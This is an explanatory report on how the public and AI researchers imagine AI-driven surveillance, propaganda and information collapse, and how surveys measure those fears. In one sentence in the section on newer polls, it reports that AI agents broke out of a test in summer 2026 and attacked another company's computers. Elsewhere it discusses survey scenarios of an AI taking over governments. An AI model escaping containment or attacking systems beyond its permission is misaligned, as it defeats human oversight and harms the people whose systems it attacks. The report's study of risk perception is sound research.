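# Surveillance, manipulation and the loss of shared truth as imagined routes to AI catastrophe

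## How do people imagine AI destroying society without physical force?

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) imagine disasters that involve no physical force. In their accounts, a government or company comes to watch everyone, machine-written propaganda determines what the public believes, or people can no longer tell what is true. The best-known disaster stories instead involve killing, with robots turning on their makers or a machine wiping out the human race. An account of how AI could cause disaster is a lay scenario when it comes from someone who does not study AI or its risks for a living.

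Specialists use a stricter vocabulary for disaster. Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, combined the two by asking about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the loss must be permanent, a dictatorship that falls after eighty years may ruin millions of lives without being an existential catastrophe. One that could never fall might qualify, though that takes a philosophical argument. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. War between great powers is a common example, because countries that would survive the fighting might still rush dangerous weapons into use. Surveillance, propaganda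 and the loss of shared truth could count as either existential catastrophes or risk factors, and lay people seldom specify which they have in mind.

People usually answer pollsters' open questions in a sentence or two, so a full sequence from first cause to ruined society emerges only from comparing many answers. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) collected longer accounts for *Anticipating Impacts*. They asked residents of the European Union to write a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video) harms the news. They kept 119 stories: 35 by ordinary news consumers, 41 by journalists, copywriters and other writers, and 43 by people who work in information technology. The stories are good evidence of how people imagine such a disaster, but poor evidence of how many expect one, because the instructions asked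 for harm and the researchers paid a bonus for the most creative, specific and believable stories.

### A state or company that watches everyone

The surveillance scenario usually runs like this:

1. A government or a large company gathers data on everybody, from street cameras, phones, purchases and messages.
2. AI does the watching. It recognises faces, reads messages and picks out people who disagree with those in charge.
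3. The rulers punish dissenters, by arrest or by quieter penalties such as the loss of a job or of permission to travel.
4. Everyone else notices and keeps quiet. Opposition groups cannot form, because their members have no private place to meet or write.
5. With no opposition left, nobody can remove the rulers.

Only the second step needs AI, since secret police have long managed the others without it. Travis M. explains the difference in *What's scaring people about AI?*, an account of a survey of 403 people in the United States. Authoritarian governments used to need huge numbers of people to monitor everyone else, and they had to search private messages for keywords or have someone read them. Software can now track faces through public places and look for dissenting ideas in what people write. He cites a case in China in which facial recognition identified a person in a full stadium and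 led to an arrest. The researchers wrote this description based on worries they found online, and the participants only rated how much it concerned them.

People tend to be vaguer when they use their own words. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 US residents wrote stories about life with chatbots and explained the values behind them, and one found it hard to trust that the technology would not be "abused by the people in power". A white-collar worker in the Netherlands, one of 80,508 users of the chatbot Claude interviewed for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, feared that AI built for advertising and spying would make everything around them "smart in a way that slightly works against me", which is a much milder harm than tyranny. Many complaints about privacy describe only the first step of the chain, and it would be a mistake to read the other four into them.

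Some people imagine companies as the rulers. In April 2026 the polling firm YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 Americans what they would tell the heads of the largest AI companies. One woman over 55 objected to "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman determining how my government should act". Specialists would call her worry power concentration, in which a small group gains control over a society and others can no longer check or reverse that control. Several writers in *My Future with My Chatbot* imagined a similar outcome with economic causes, in which chatbots take people's jobs and everyone comes to depend on a few technology firms.

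In both versions, a human gives the orders. The 1,100 respondents in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) thought it likely that within ten years AI "supervises our private life", but on balance unlikely that it "makes political decisions". They seem to expect AI to work for rulers rather than rule.

### Propaganda that nobody can resist

Here the public keeps its freedom on paper:

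1. A party, a foreign government or a company acquires AI that writes fluent messages at almost no cost.
2. It uses personal data to work out what each voter wants or fears, and it sends the messages through fake accounts that look like ordinary people.
3. Voters change their minds without knowing who has been working on them.
4. Elections go ahead, but the results follow the wishes of whoever runs the system.

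People fear manipulation, which means changing what someone believes or does by bypassing or deceiving their judgment. Open persuasion is different because the listener knows who is speaking and can answer back. In YouGov's British interviews, also in April 2026, a London woman said that social media had already manipulated people into believing political campaigns by preying on fear and bigotry, and that AI could do this "on steroids".

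The second step includes two different mechanisms, tailoring and volume. As an example of tailoring, Travis M. describes marketing messages that a company fits to a single person using everything it knows about them. For volume, Travis M. asks readers to picture millions of fake accounts that behave like normal people most of the time and then, "at the flip of a switch", all start to push the same line. Tailoring works on a person's private wishes and fears, while a crowd of fake accounts works on the habit of judging an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Evidence that one mechanism fails would therefore not show that the other does.

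People who write these stories usually imagine others as the victims. Some of the writers whom Kieslich and colleagues recruited singled out old or illiterate people as easy targets, and one had the main character think that "swathes of people would not question whether an image was real". People expect the media to sway others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. This is a reason for some caution, because if nearly everyone believes that nearly everyone else is gullible, the public will overestimate what propaganda can do.

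### Fabrications that leave no shared facts

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The word dates from 2017, when a user of the website Reddit began to post pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. In the lost-truth scenario such fakes damage much more than the reputation of the people in them:

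1. Cheap tools let anyone produce convincing false text, pictures, sound and video.
2. The fakes spread faster than journalists and fact-checkers can examine them.
3. People who have been fooled a few times start to doubt genuine material as well. Guilty people take advantage of the doubt and call real evidence fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.
4. Each group falls back on the sources it already likes, and some people give up on the news altogether.
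5. Courts, elections and public debate stop working, because nobody can prove anything to an opponent.

The end point is information collapse, a state in which people cannot tell reliable information from unreliable, or stop trying.

Most of the steps in these imagined routes appear in survey answers. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) quotes a man in his thirties who said that "AI can create misinformation a lot faster than people can". Another man, in his forties, feared that "innocent people could be framed for doing or saying things they didn't do/say". In Change Research's US poll from February 2026, *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, a voter wrote, "Already can’t believe most of what you see on internet".

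The man who fears a frame-up and the voter in the Change Research poll have opposite problems in mind, though they may sound as if they agree. The man assumes that the public will believe the fake. In one of the stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected, for example, a character called Artur protests his innocence in vain because the evidence against him looks overwhelming. The voter has stopped believing what he sees. Only a public made up of people like him has reached information collapse. It would not condemn anyone on the strength of a video, whether innocent like Artur or guilty.

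In these scenarios, shared truth can also be lost without anyone intending harm. Some of the European writers invented malicious politicians, but others blamed newsrooms that, under pressure to cut costs and publish first, let AI write articles that nobody checked. A Claude user in the United States attributed the same outcome to ordinary software errors, telling Anthropic that an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong makes everything suspect and imposes a permanent "fact-check tax".

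Many of the European stories end well. Unprompted, the writers added a brave investigative journalist, a technical fix or a new law, and in one story strict regulation gradually cleans up a toxic social media environment. These writers imagine serious damage that a society can repair, whereas specialists have permanent damage in mind.

### How people join the scenarios

The three scenarios combine in several ways. In the most familiar, the loss of shared truth leads to dictatorship. Fakes multiply until citizens no longer agree on basic facts, and political debate breaks down. A tired and frightened public then elects a strongman who promises order. He installs surveillance, perhaps on the pretext of stopping the lies, and uses it to stay in power.

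Kieslich and colleagues found the first half of this sequence in the stories their participants wrote. The writers linked fakes to the manipulation of voters, often to benefit right-wing or populist parties, and linked false news to polarisation and then to open conflict. "The tensions started to mount and mount until the first fights broke out", one of them wrote. Social division mostly came late in a story, as the result of other harms. Surveillance is not among the ten themes into which the researchers sorted the stories, as might be expected from a task about news. One man over 55 in YouGov's British interviews described a wider range of dangers. He foresaw greed, war and the collapse of society, said that AI already helps governments to fight wars cheaply and that the manipulation of news was getting very sophisticated, and concluded, "It will all end in chaos". But he didn't explain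 how one of these leads to another. The complete route, from fakes to a strongman to cameras, comes more from essays and novels than from respondents' recorded answers.

Surveillance can also come first, because whoever watches everyone learns what each person fears and wants and can use this to tailor propaganda. YouGov's analysis placed the London woman's remark about political campaigns under privacy and surveillance, although the published excerpt does not mention spying. The two subjects were apparently connected in the conversation, or at least in how the software sorted it.

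Irresistible propaganda and information collapse are harder to combine, because the first needs people who believe what they read and the second produces people who believe nothing. A society could move from the first condition to the second as repeated deception wears down trust, or different groups could be in different conditions at once. The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that the mass audience of totalitarian propaganda was gullible and cynical at the same time. It would believe the worst absurdity, and when it learned that the leaders had lied, it would claim to have known all along and admire their cleverness. If she was right, the loss of shared truth makes people more susceptible to propaganda.

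Survey categories tend to hide these differences. Anthropic grouped deepfakes, propaganda at scale and the erosion of shared reality as misinformation. It counted authoritarian control together with everyday privacy violations, and put uncontrollable AI and extinction in a separate category, existential risk. These counts cannot distinguish people who fear being manipulated from people who fear never knowing what is true.

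### Where the images come from

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) contains all three scenarios. Its citizens live with telescreens, which both broadcast propaganda and watch the room. They cannot tell when the Thought Police are looking, so they behave as if someone always is. The hero, Winston Smith, rewrites old newspapers at the Ministry of Truth so that no remaining record can contradict the ruling party. Orwell also imagined machines that produce popular songs and novels. In later fiction, the danger comes from companies and the public. In Dave Eggers's *The Circle* (2013), a technology firm persuades people to give up their privacy. In "Nosedive", a 2016 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, everyone rates everyone else by phone, and a low rating shuts a person out of good housing and flights.

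There is little direct evidence that people got their fears from these books and programmes. *From tools to thieves* (2025) sorted the metaphors that people use for AI into twenty groups, and the only science fiction in them was the Terminator and other robots. But people who are asked what AI resembles are more likely to name a machine than a government, so this finding is only weak evidence against Orwell's influence.

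Experience of earlier technology has shaped these fears more visibly. Anthropic (2026), reporting a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, noted that the most common fears about AI all existed before it, and gave the spread of misinformation on social media as one precedent. People often use the word "already" in their answers. The London woman had "already seen" social media manipulate voters, the voter in the Change Research poll "already" could not believe the internet, and a writer in *My Future with My Chatbot* expected AI to worsen the "fake news" of the past few US elections. They expect AI to continue a trend that they believe they can see. Some examples are well known. In 2014 a hoax about an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana spread online, and many people suspect that Russia was behind it. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the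 data of tens of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. Such operations may not have changed many votes, in which case the trend starts from a lower level than people think.

News from China gave people who described the surveillance scenario a real country to cite. In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan for a "social credit system", to be in place by 2020. Many Western reports said computers would use camera footage, shopping and friendships to calculate a single score for every citizen, which would determine who could travel or get a loan. Mike Pence, then US vice president, spoke in 2018 of "an Orwellian system" for controlling almost every part of human life.

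China has no national social credit score. The system is a loose collection of official records and blacklists, and much of it tracks whether companies pay their taxes, honour contracts and obey safety rules. The courts keep a list of people who refuse to comply with judgments, usually over debts, and those people cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. This penalty follows from a court case and requires no AI. A few cities tried out points for residents. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, people started with 1,000 points, lost some for offences such as bad driving and gained some for volunteering. Western journalists often confused these trials with Sesame Credit, an optional score that a private payments company offered its customers, and assumed that a score covered the whole country.

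The reports also conflated social credit with Chinese policing, which is where the surveillance takes place. In the Xinjiang region, police have combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phone searches in a platform that flags Uyghurs and other Muslims for questioning. Some of the people it flagged ended up in detention camps.

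## How common are these fears?

The figures vary widely depending on how pollsters ask. Between half and five-sixths of Americans say misinformation worries them when a survey names it as a possible harm, but roughly one in seven mention it when they describe their worries about AI in their own words. Slightly fewer people worry about surveillance, and that share also drops when they answer in their own words. With either method, more people worry about these harms than about AI escaping human control or wiping out humanity.

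### When the survey names the fear

The survey behind *What's scaring people about AI?*, described in full in Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, comes closest to covering all three scenarios by name. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and tools about reasoning, showed 403 participants sixteen concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order. Participants rated each from 0 ("Not at all concerned") to 4 ("Extremely concerned"). Misinformation, including deepfakes, ranked first, scams and the manipulation of individuals second, authoritarian control third, job losses fourth and power concentration fifth. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, ranked thirteenth. Every concern averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned") except the possible suffering of AI systems.

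Only part of this order is reliable, because each average has a margin of error and the margins of neighbouring concerns often overlap. The top three are clearly above everything from fifth place down, so the participants were more worried about authoritarian control than about power concentration. That is a little odd, since a regime that nobody can remove is the worst case of concentrated power, but the wording may explain it. The item on authoritarian control mentioned surveillance and the loss of freedoms, while the item on power concentration referred to "monopolizing advanced AI systems and their benefits", which sounds more like an issue of competition law.

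The survey's categories also fit the three scenarios only loosely. The misinformation item covered fabricated text, deepfakes and swarms of bots that undermine "public trust and democratic processes", so it includes both propaganda and the loss of shared truth. The item on scams and manipulation was mostly about fraud, such as a faked voice on the phone or a phishing message written for one person. Its second-place ranking is therefore weak evidence of how many people fear political propaganda.

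The survey itself may have frightened people into giving high ratings. Before each rating, 203 of the participants read a long description with examples, while the other 200 read a one-sentence definition. The long descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail is unlikely to distort the results of such surveys much. The experiment supports that narrow conclusion, but the short definitions were alarming too. The one for authoritarian control referred to "pervasive surveillance, manipulation, and suppression of freedoms on a massive scale". Nobody rated a neutral phrase such as "governments using AI to monitor the public", so the effect of the frightening words themselves is unknown.

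People who gave one concern a high score also tended to give the others high scores. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A high score for surveillance therefore reflects concern about surveillance but also, in large part, a person's general unease about AI.

Anthropic's US survey, the Public Record, had a far larger sample. In November and December 2025, 51,993 people aged 16 and over marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss worried 64%, "cognitive dependency" (becoming unable to think without AI) 56%, and misinformation 52%. Anthropic also names surveillance among the most common fears, and reports that people cited criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

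More than a quarter but fewer than half of the respondents worried about surveillance. It was not among the three harms that worried a majority, but it ranked above a rogue AI that destroys civilisation, which came last. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking* gives the figure for that last harm as 27%. Surveillance ranked near the top of the list, so its figure is probably in the upper part of the range.

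Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose any of the top four points on a five-point scale, so the 52% includes people who are only somewhat worried. This may also be why job loss led its list but came fourth in Clearer Thinking's, for which Travis M. averaged how strong the worry was. A harm that worries many people mildly will rank higher by a count than by an average.

The highest figures come from YouGov, which surveyed 2,177 US adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 84% were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 76% about government surveillance, while 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. But the questions were about technology in general, which includes social media, smartphones and ordinary street cameras. In the same survey, 53% said social media had been bad for society and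 43% said the same of AI, so a good part of the concern probably has little to do with AI. People who had worked in the technology industry gave much the same answers as everyone else, with 86% concerned about misinformation and 71% about government surveillance.

People are particularly negative about AI's effect on privacy when pollsters ask about AI alone. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters whether AI helps or hurts in six areas. On privacy, 63% said it hurts and 13% said it helps. This was the most negative result of the six, worse than job creation (56% to 21%). Jobs ranked above every other fear in one large survey and below privacy in this poll four months later. But voters who say AI hurts privacy may be thinking of advertisers rather than the police, and may not be especially afraid of either.

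### When people use their own words

Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users across 159 countries in December 2025. It didn't give them a list of fears to choose from, which avoided reminding them of things they had not been thinking about. A version of Claude conducted the interviews. It first asked what people would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude also sorted the answers and could put one interview in several categories.

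People raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common was that AI is unreliable (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Misinformation came up in 13.6% of interviews and surveillance or privacy in 13.1%, each about twice the share for existential risk (6.7%). Democracy and political integrity accounted for 3%. About 11% of people had no concerns.

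The surveillance category also included everyday complaints about personal data, so at most 13.1% of interviewees described anything like a surveillance state. But the order of the questions may have led people to mention political fears less often. Someone who has just said that AI could free up time for their children will naturally think next of things that would spoil this, such as busier workdays or a lost job. People might have mentioned more political fears if the interview had opened with a question about society.

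Anthropic, which sells Claude, sponsored both of these studies. In the interviews, Claude asked the questions and classified the answers, and the people answering were Anthropic's customers. Those who distrust AI most are unlikely to have an account. The Public Record has less of this problem because the polling firm YouGov surveyed its own panel, which included people who never use AI, and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic still chose the 20 harms and decided what counted as worried. It is unclear which way Anthropic's interests would bias the results. The company benefits from a calm public because it sells AI, but it also campaigns for safety rules, and public worry helps that campaign.

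A smaller academic study reached similar figures. For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 330 US residents to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Participants described their fears and hopes in a few sentences before seeing anyone else's opinions, and the researchers grouped the responses into themes. Fewer jobs was by far the largest theme, with 144 mentions. Irresponsible use of AI had 66 and misinformation had 55.

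Most of the participants who wrote about misinformation cited deepfakes. One feared "videos of public figures saying things they never did". Surveillance has no separate count because Moreira and colleagues grouped it with crime, exploitation by companies and governments, energy consumption and copyright breaches under irresponsible use. They also say that the public fears AI getting out of control, but that fear is not among the five most common themes in the participants' responses. Two of those themes were mainly hopes, for better medicine and less drudgery.

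The researchers compared these answers with magazine interviews of 100 prominent people in AI, chosen from a list *Time* published in 2023. Loss of privacy was the second most common theme in those interviews, after jobs, and much of it was about tracking and surveillance. It seems to have been a more distinct subject for people who work on AI than for the public, although the magazine's reporters asked different questions.

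### Why 52% and 13.6% can both be right

| Study | Who answered | How they answered | Misinformation | Surveillance | Rogue AI or human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2,177 US adult citizens | Rated listed effects of technology in general | 84% | 76% | 41% |
| Anthropic, Public Record | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over | Rated 20 listed harms from AI | 52% | Between 27% and 50% | 27% |
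| Anthropic, interviews | 80,508 Claude users worldwide | Own words | 13.6% | 13.1%, including privacy | 6.7% |
| Moreira and colleagues | 330 US residents | Own words | At most 17% | No separate count | Not among the five main themes |

The length of the list could explain the whole gap between the two Anthropic figures, 52% and 13.6%. In the Public Record, three harms worried 64%, 56% and 52% of people, and each of the other seventeen worried at least 27% but less than half. These shares add up to an average of between six and ten worries per person, compared with 2.3 in the interviews, where people came up with their own. People who report about three or four times as many worries will report each one more often, and 52% is 3.8 times 13.6%.

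The two groups also differ because Claude users have chosen to use AI, and enthusiasts seem to worry less. About 6% of respondents to the Public Record used AI every day both at work and at home, and they were less worried than the public about each of the 20 harms. But the method probably matters more than the population. The participants in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* resembled the general public, yet at most 17% of them raised misinformation (55 mentions among 330 people), which is much closer to the figure for Claude users than to 52%.

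The prompted figure is best read as the share of people who will agree that misinformation worries them, and the unprompted figure as the share who think of it first or second. Neither directly counts the people who fear the collapse of shared truth. People can hold very dark beliefs about AI and seldom think about them. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Only 6% of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely therefore didn't name AI, and people who worry about deepfakes may also seldom think about them.

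Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the same people answered in the same way. Misinformation was about twice as common a fear as rogue AI or extinction in the Public Record (52% against 27%), in the Claude interviews (13.6% against 6.7%) and in YouGov's survey (84% against 41%). The ratios are this close partly by chance, since the three studies defined the worst case differently. But the order is the same whether people tick boxes or talk freely, and Clearer Thinking's participants also put misinformation far above superintelligence. This ranking doesn't show whether people regard misinformation as a catastrophe or as a serious nuisance.

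### Who worries, and about whom

Concern about surveillance came up in 17% of Anthropic's interviews in Western Europe and 7% of those in East Asia, where people talked more about losing the ability to think for themselves.

In the United States, concern about AI seems to have begun to divide along party lines. In October 2025, Travis M. found no link between being conservative or progressive and overall concern about AI, and soon afterwards Anthropic found little division between the parties on most questions. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of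 AI very serious. The surveys asked different questions, so some of the change may come from the wording, but a gap of more than 20 points is hard to reconcile with the near-agreement of late 2025.

Attitudes to surveillance also depend on who is watching. In YouGov's survey, 76% of people were concerned about government surveillance, but when Quinnipiac University Poll questioned adults a few weeks later, 45% favoured the military's use of AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44% opposed it. The mention of security will have persuaded some respondents, and the question left open whom the military would watch. Opposition was 58% among adults born from 1997 onwards and 29% among those born before 1946.

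Trust in the institution probably explains some of this. In YouGov's survey, 77% of Republicans but 47% of Democrats trusted the military to use technology responsibly, and 22% of all respondents trusted politicians to do so. A person can therefore fear one part of the state and welcome cameras run by another, and a single question about "government surveillance" won't capture that difference.

People tend to fear more for society than for themselves. In Clearer Thinking's survey, 43% were more concerned about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives, and only 2.4% felt the reverse. Similarly, 90% of the people YouGov questioned trusted themselves to use technology responsibly, while 57% trusted individual people in general. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll from May 2026 in which 55% of US adults were not confident that others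 would keep the ability to think critically and evaluate information, and only 15% were confident.

This fits the third-person effect, but the fear could still be justified, because people may be too confident about themselves rather than too pessimistic about others. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, 56% felt able to tell a real video from one made by AI, yet 28% said they had shared a video and later learned that AI had generated it. Others have presumably shared one and never found out. In the poll by Rainie and Anderson, 22% of chatbot users said they had felt manipulated, but they were describing their own dealings with a chatbot, not a campaign to sway an election.

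### Newer polls

Most of these surveys took place before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's computers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September under the same title as the March survey, followed a wave of warnings about such rogue agents. In it, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is far more than the 27% who worried about rogue AI in the Public Record and the 41% who told YouGov they feared a technology would end the human race.

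The news may have raised the figure, but the wording must account for some of the difference. It takes less alarm to be concerned that AI could potentially threaten survival than to be concerned that a technology will end the human race. Americans also hadn't become more negative about AI in general. The share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

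The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked Americans to choose between two dangers, so they could not simply say yes to both. Even after a summer of news about rogue agents, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll did not separate types of harm by humans, so the 52% includes people thinking of weapons, terrorism or crime as well as those thinking of surveillance and propaganda.

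Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that respondents to Chapman University's survey of American fears, released in October, were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of cyberterrorism, climate change or running short of money. Harm to politics could mean faked speeches, large numbers of fake accounts or lobbying by technology companies, and only the first two belong to the scenarios of propaganda and lost truth.

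## Do the public and AI researchers see these harms as catastrophic?

Some specialists see these harms as potentially catastrophic, but there is little evidence that the public does. In late 2025, experts on false information put the chance that it would do catastrophic harm by 2030 at about one in eight, though a large enough financial loss could count as a catastrophe. AI researchers in general worry about deepfakes, propaganda and authoritarian control, but most surveys of them measured only how worried they were. The best evidence on the public comes from one study of a few hundred US voters. Those who thought the loss of reliable information would do great damage tended to think the same of a financial crash. The researchers reported no such link with the collapse of civilisation.

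How much people worry about these harms is a poor guide to whether they see them as catastrophic. A parent who dreads a faked video of their child can be extremely concerned about deepfakes without expecting civilisation to collapse.

### Which dangers people rate alike

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked about catastrophe more directly. In October 2023 they surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 experts who had published at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. Participants read 18 scenarios of harm from advanced AI. For each one, they estimated the chance that it would happen within "the next decade or two", then rated its impact on a slider from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic".

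Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did. The researchers classed three scenarios as existential: an AI-run dystopia, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Both groups thought these were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but much more damaging.

To see which dangers people rate alike, Gruetzemacher and colleagues calculated the correlation between ratings for every pair of scenarios, separately for voters and experts. The correlation is positive if, for example, voters who rate the impact of a cyberattack above average also tend to rate the impact of a terrorist attack above average. The researchers called scenarios a cluster if the correlation was above 0.5.

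In the impact ratings, both experts and voters linked information warfare with the loss of reliable information, and great-power war with authoritarianism. Experts also grouped war and authoritarianism with the catastrophic risks, such as the collapse of civilisation. Voters grouped the loss of reliable information with cyberattacks and with economic harms such as a financial meltdown. Experts seem to put the spread of authoritarian power in the same class as the end of civilisation, while voters seem to put the loss of shared truth in the same class as a very bad recession.

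That reading goes slightly beyond what the method can show, because a correlation doesn't depend on how high the ratings are. If every voter rated information collapse ten points below extinction, the correlation would be perfect, even though they all considered it less harmful. A correlation also can't show that anyone thinks one danger would lead to the other.

The clusters are also less distinct than they look. General unease about AI may account for some of them, since the average correlation in Clearer Thinking's survey was 0.48, just below Gruetzemacher and colleagues' cutoff. With 118 experts, a true correlation of 0.5 can easily appear as anything from about 0.35 to 0.62 by chance, so a pair of scenarios may count as linked in one group and not in the other even if the groups don't really differ. The paper's text and chart caption also disagree about which half of the chart shows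 impact. If the caption is right, the differences between voters and experts described above come from the likelihood ratings.

The wording of the questions matters even more. Participants often read about one event and then rated the impact of something milder or vaguer:

| Scenario | What might happen | What participants rated the impact of |
|---|---|---|
| Lost truth | Society becomes unable to determine "what information is true or reliable" | "a gradual distortion of knowledge" |
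| Propaganda | An adversary uses deepfakes and persuasive falsehoods to destabilise a country or sway its elections | "a successful information warfare campaign" |
| Privacy | Protections weaken, for example because surveillance becomes "more common and more acceptable" | "risks to privacy protections" |
| Authoritarian power | Countries with better AI tilt the world's balance of power towards authoritarianism | "losing an AI race" |
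| AI-run dystopia | AI "overtakes existing global governments" and rules in a way most people reject | "an advanced AI dystopia" |

A gradual distortion of knowledge sounds much less serious than a society that cannot establish any facts. This difference alone could explain why voters didn't group the loss of shared truth with the collapse of civilisation. Similarly, experts who gave a high rating to "losing an AI race" may have been thinking of military defeat rather than life under a dictator.

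The clearest result concerns the AI-run dystopia, in which people might live under constant surveillance, in extreme poverty or without freedom of religion. Its impact ratings correlated with those for the collapse of civilisation at 0.81 among experts and 0.74 among voters, the strongest correlations for which the paper gives figures. The correlations with extinction were 0.73 and 0.66. These are far enough above 0.5 that a general habit of giving high ratings is unlikely to explain them fully. Both groups seem to put total loss of freedom in the same class as the collapse of civilisation.

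But in this scenario AI takes over the world's governments, whereas lay people usually imagine a human in charge. None of the 18 scenarios described a human dictator using AI to control their own population, so the study cannot show whether voters would rate that as highly. They might well think it less serious, since human dictators die and sometimes lose power.

In the likelihood ratings, voters who expected the geopolitical dangers, which included propaganda campaigns and the rise of authoritarian power, also tended to expect the catastrophic ones. These expectations were less strongly correlated among experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that voters commonly link misuse of AI to political and economic risks, and link those in turn to catastrophe. Some voters may have this chain of events in mind, but people who expect everything to go wrong would give the same answers.

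### How worried AI researchers are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey from the fall of 2023 in which 1,345 of the participating AI researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

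AI researchers share the public's fears. Concern about authoritarian control was as common as concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, which could kill millions (73% for each). But the survey's report warns that the answers don't show whether researchers found a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, so a researcher could have rated them an extreme concern because they were certain to spread, and given an engineered virus the same rating because it would be terrible even if it was unlikely.

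University College London ran a larger survey in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had recently written papers on AI. When researchers picked AI's negative effects from a list, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public had chosen the same three in an official survey in 2023. According to Santa Cruz Works' *AI’s Promise and Peril*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, 77% of the researchers and 68% of the public agreed that AI makes misinformation worse.

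The UCL team also asked the researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 8.8% wrote about misinformation, 4.0% about privacy, 3.9% about power concentration and 1.9% about manipulation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The public's prompted and unprompted answers differ in the same way, but both UCL figures come from the same group of people, so a different mix of respondents can't explain the drop from 77% to 8.8%. Asking for a single worry explains part of it.

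These counts probably miss some people who fear surveillance or propaganda. The two largest categories were malicious use (10.6%) and misuse (9.9%). Karanam read and sorted the answers by hand, and notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse said what kind they meant. A researcher who feared "the wrong hands" could have meant secret police or students cheating in exams.

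Most of the researchers do not seem to expect these harms to end in disaster. In the same survey, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Someone could hold the majority view and still see a small chance of catastrophe, but it would be a strange view for someone who expected disinformation to destroy society.

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that their results correct an excessive focus on extinction. They criticise the 2023 survey because an organisation concerned with existential risk ran it, and because they say asking for a probability of human extinction hides the diversity of researchers' opinions. But their own question can hide concern about extinction. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, but worries more about fake news because it is already here, would count only under misinformation. The two surveys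 are compatible if many researchers think that way.

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15% and UCL's had 7.6%, so neither sample necessarily represents the field. Researchers answered the 2023 survey about a year after ChatGPT's release, and later surveys asked different questions, so the results can't show whether concern about false information or authoritarian control has since risen or fallen.

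### When experts are told what counts as a catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the ambiguity of "concern" by defining how bad an outcome would have to be to count as each level of harm. They recruited 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

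The top level began at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but it also included harms that don't involve killing, such as "authoritarian lock-in", a "total surveillance state" and a "global breakdown of truth and trust". An authoritarian takeover that might later be reversed was one level down, under severe harm, as was nationwide disinformation that leads to unrest. The scale therefore roughly separates damage a society can repair from damage that may be permanent.

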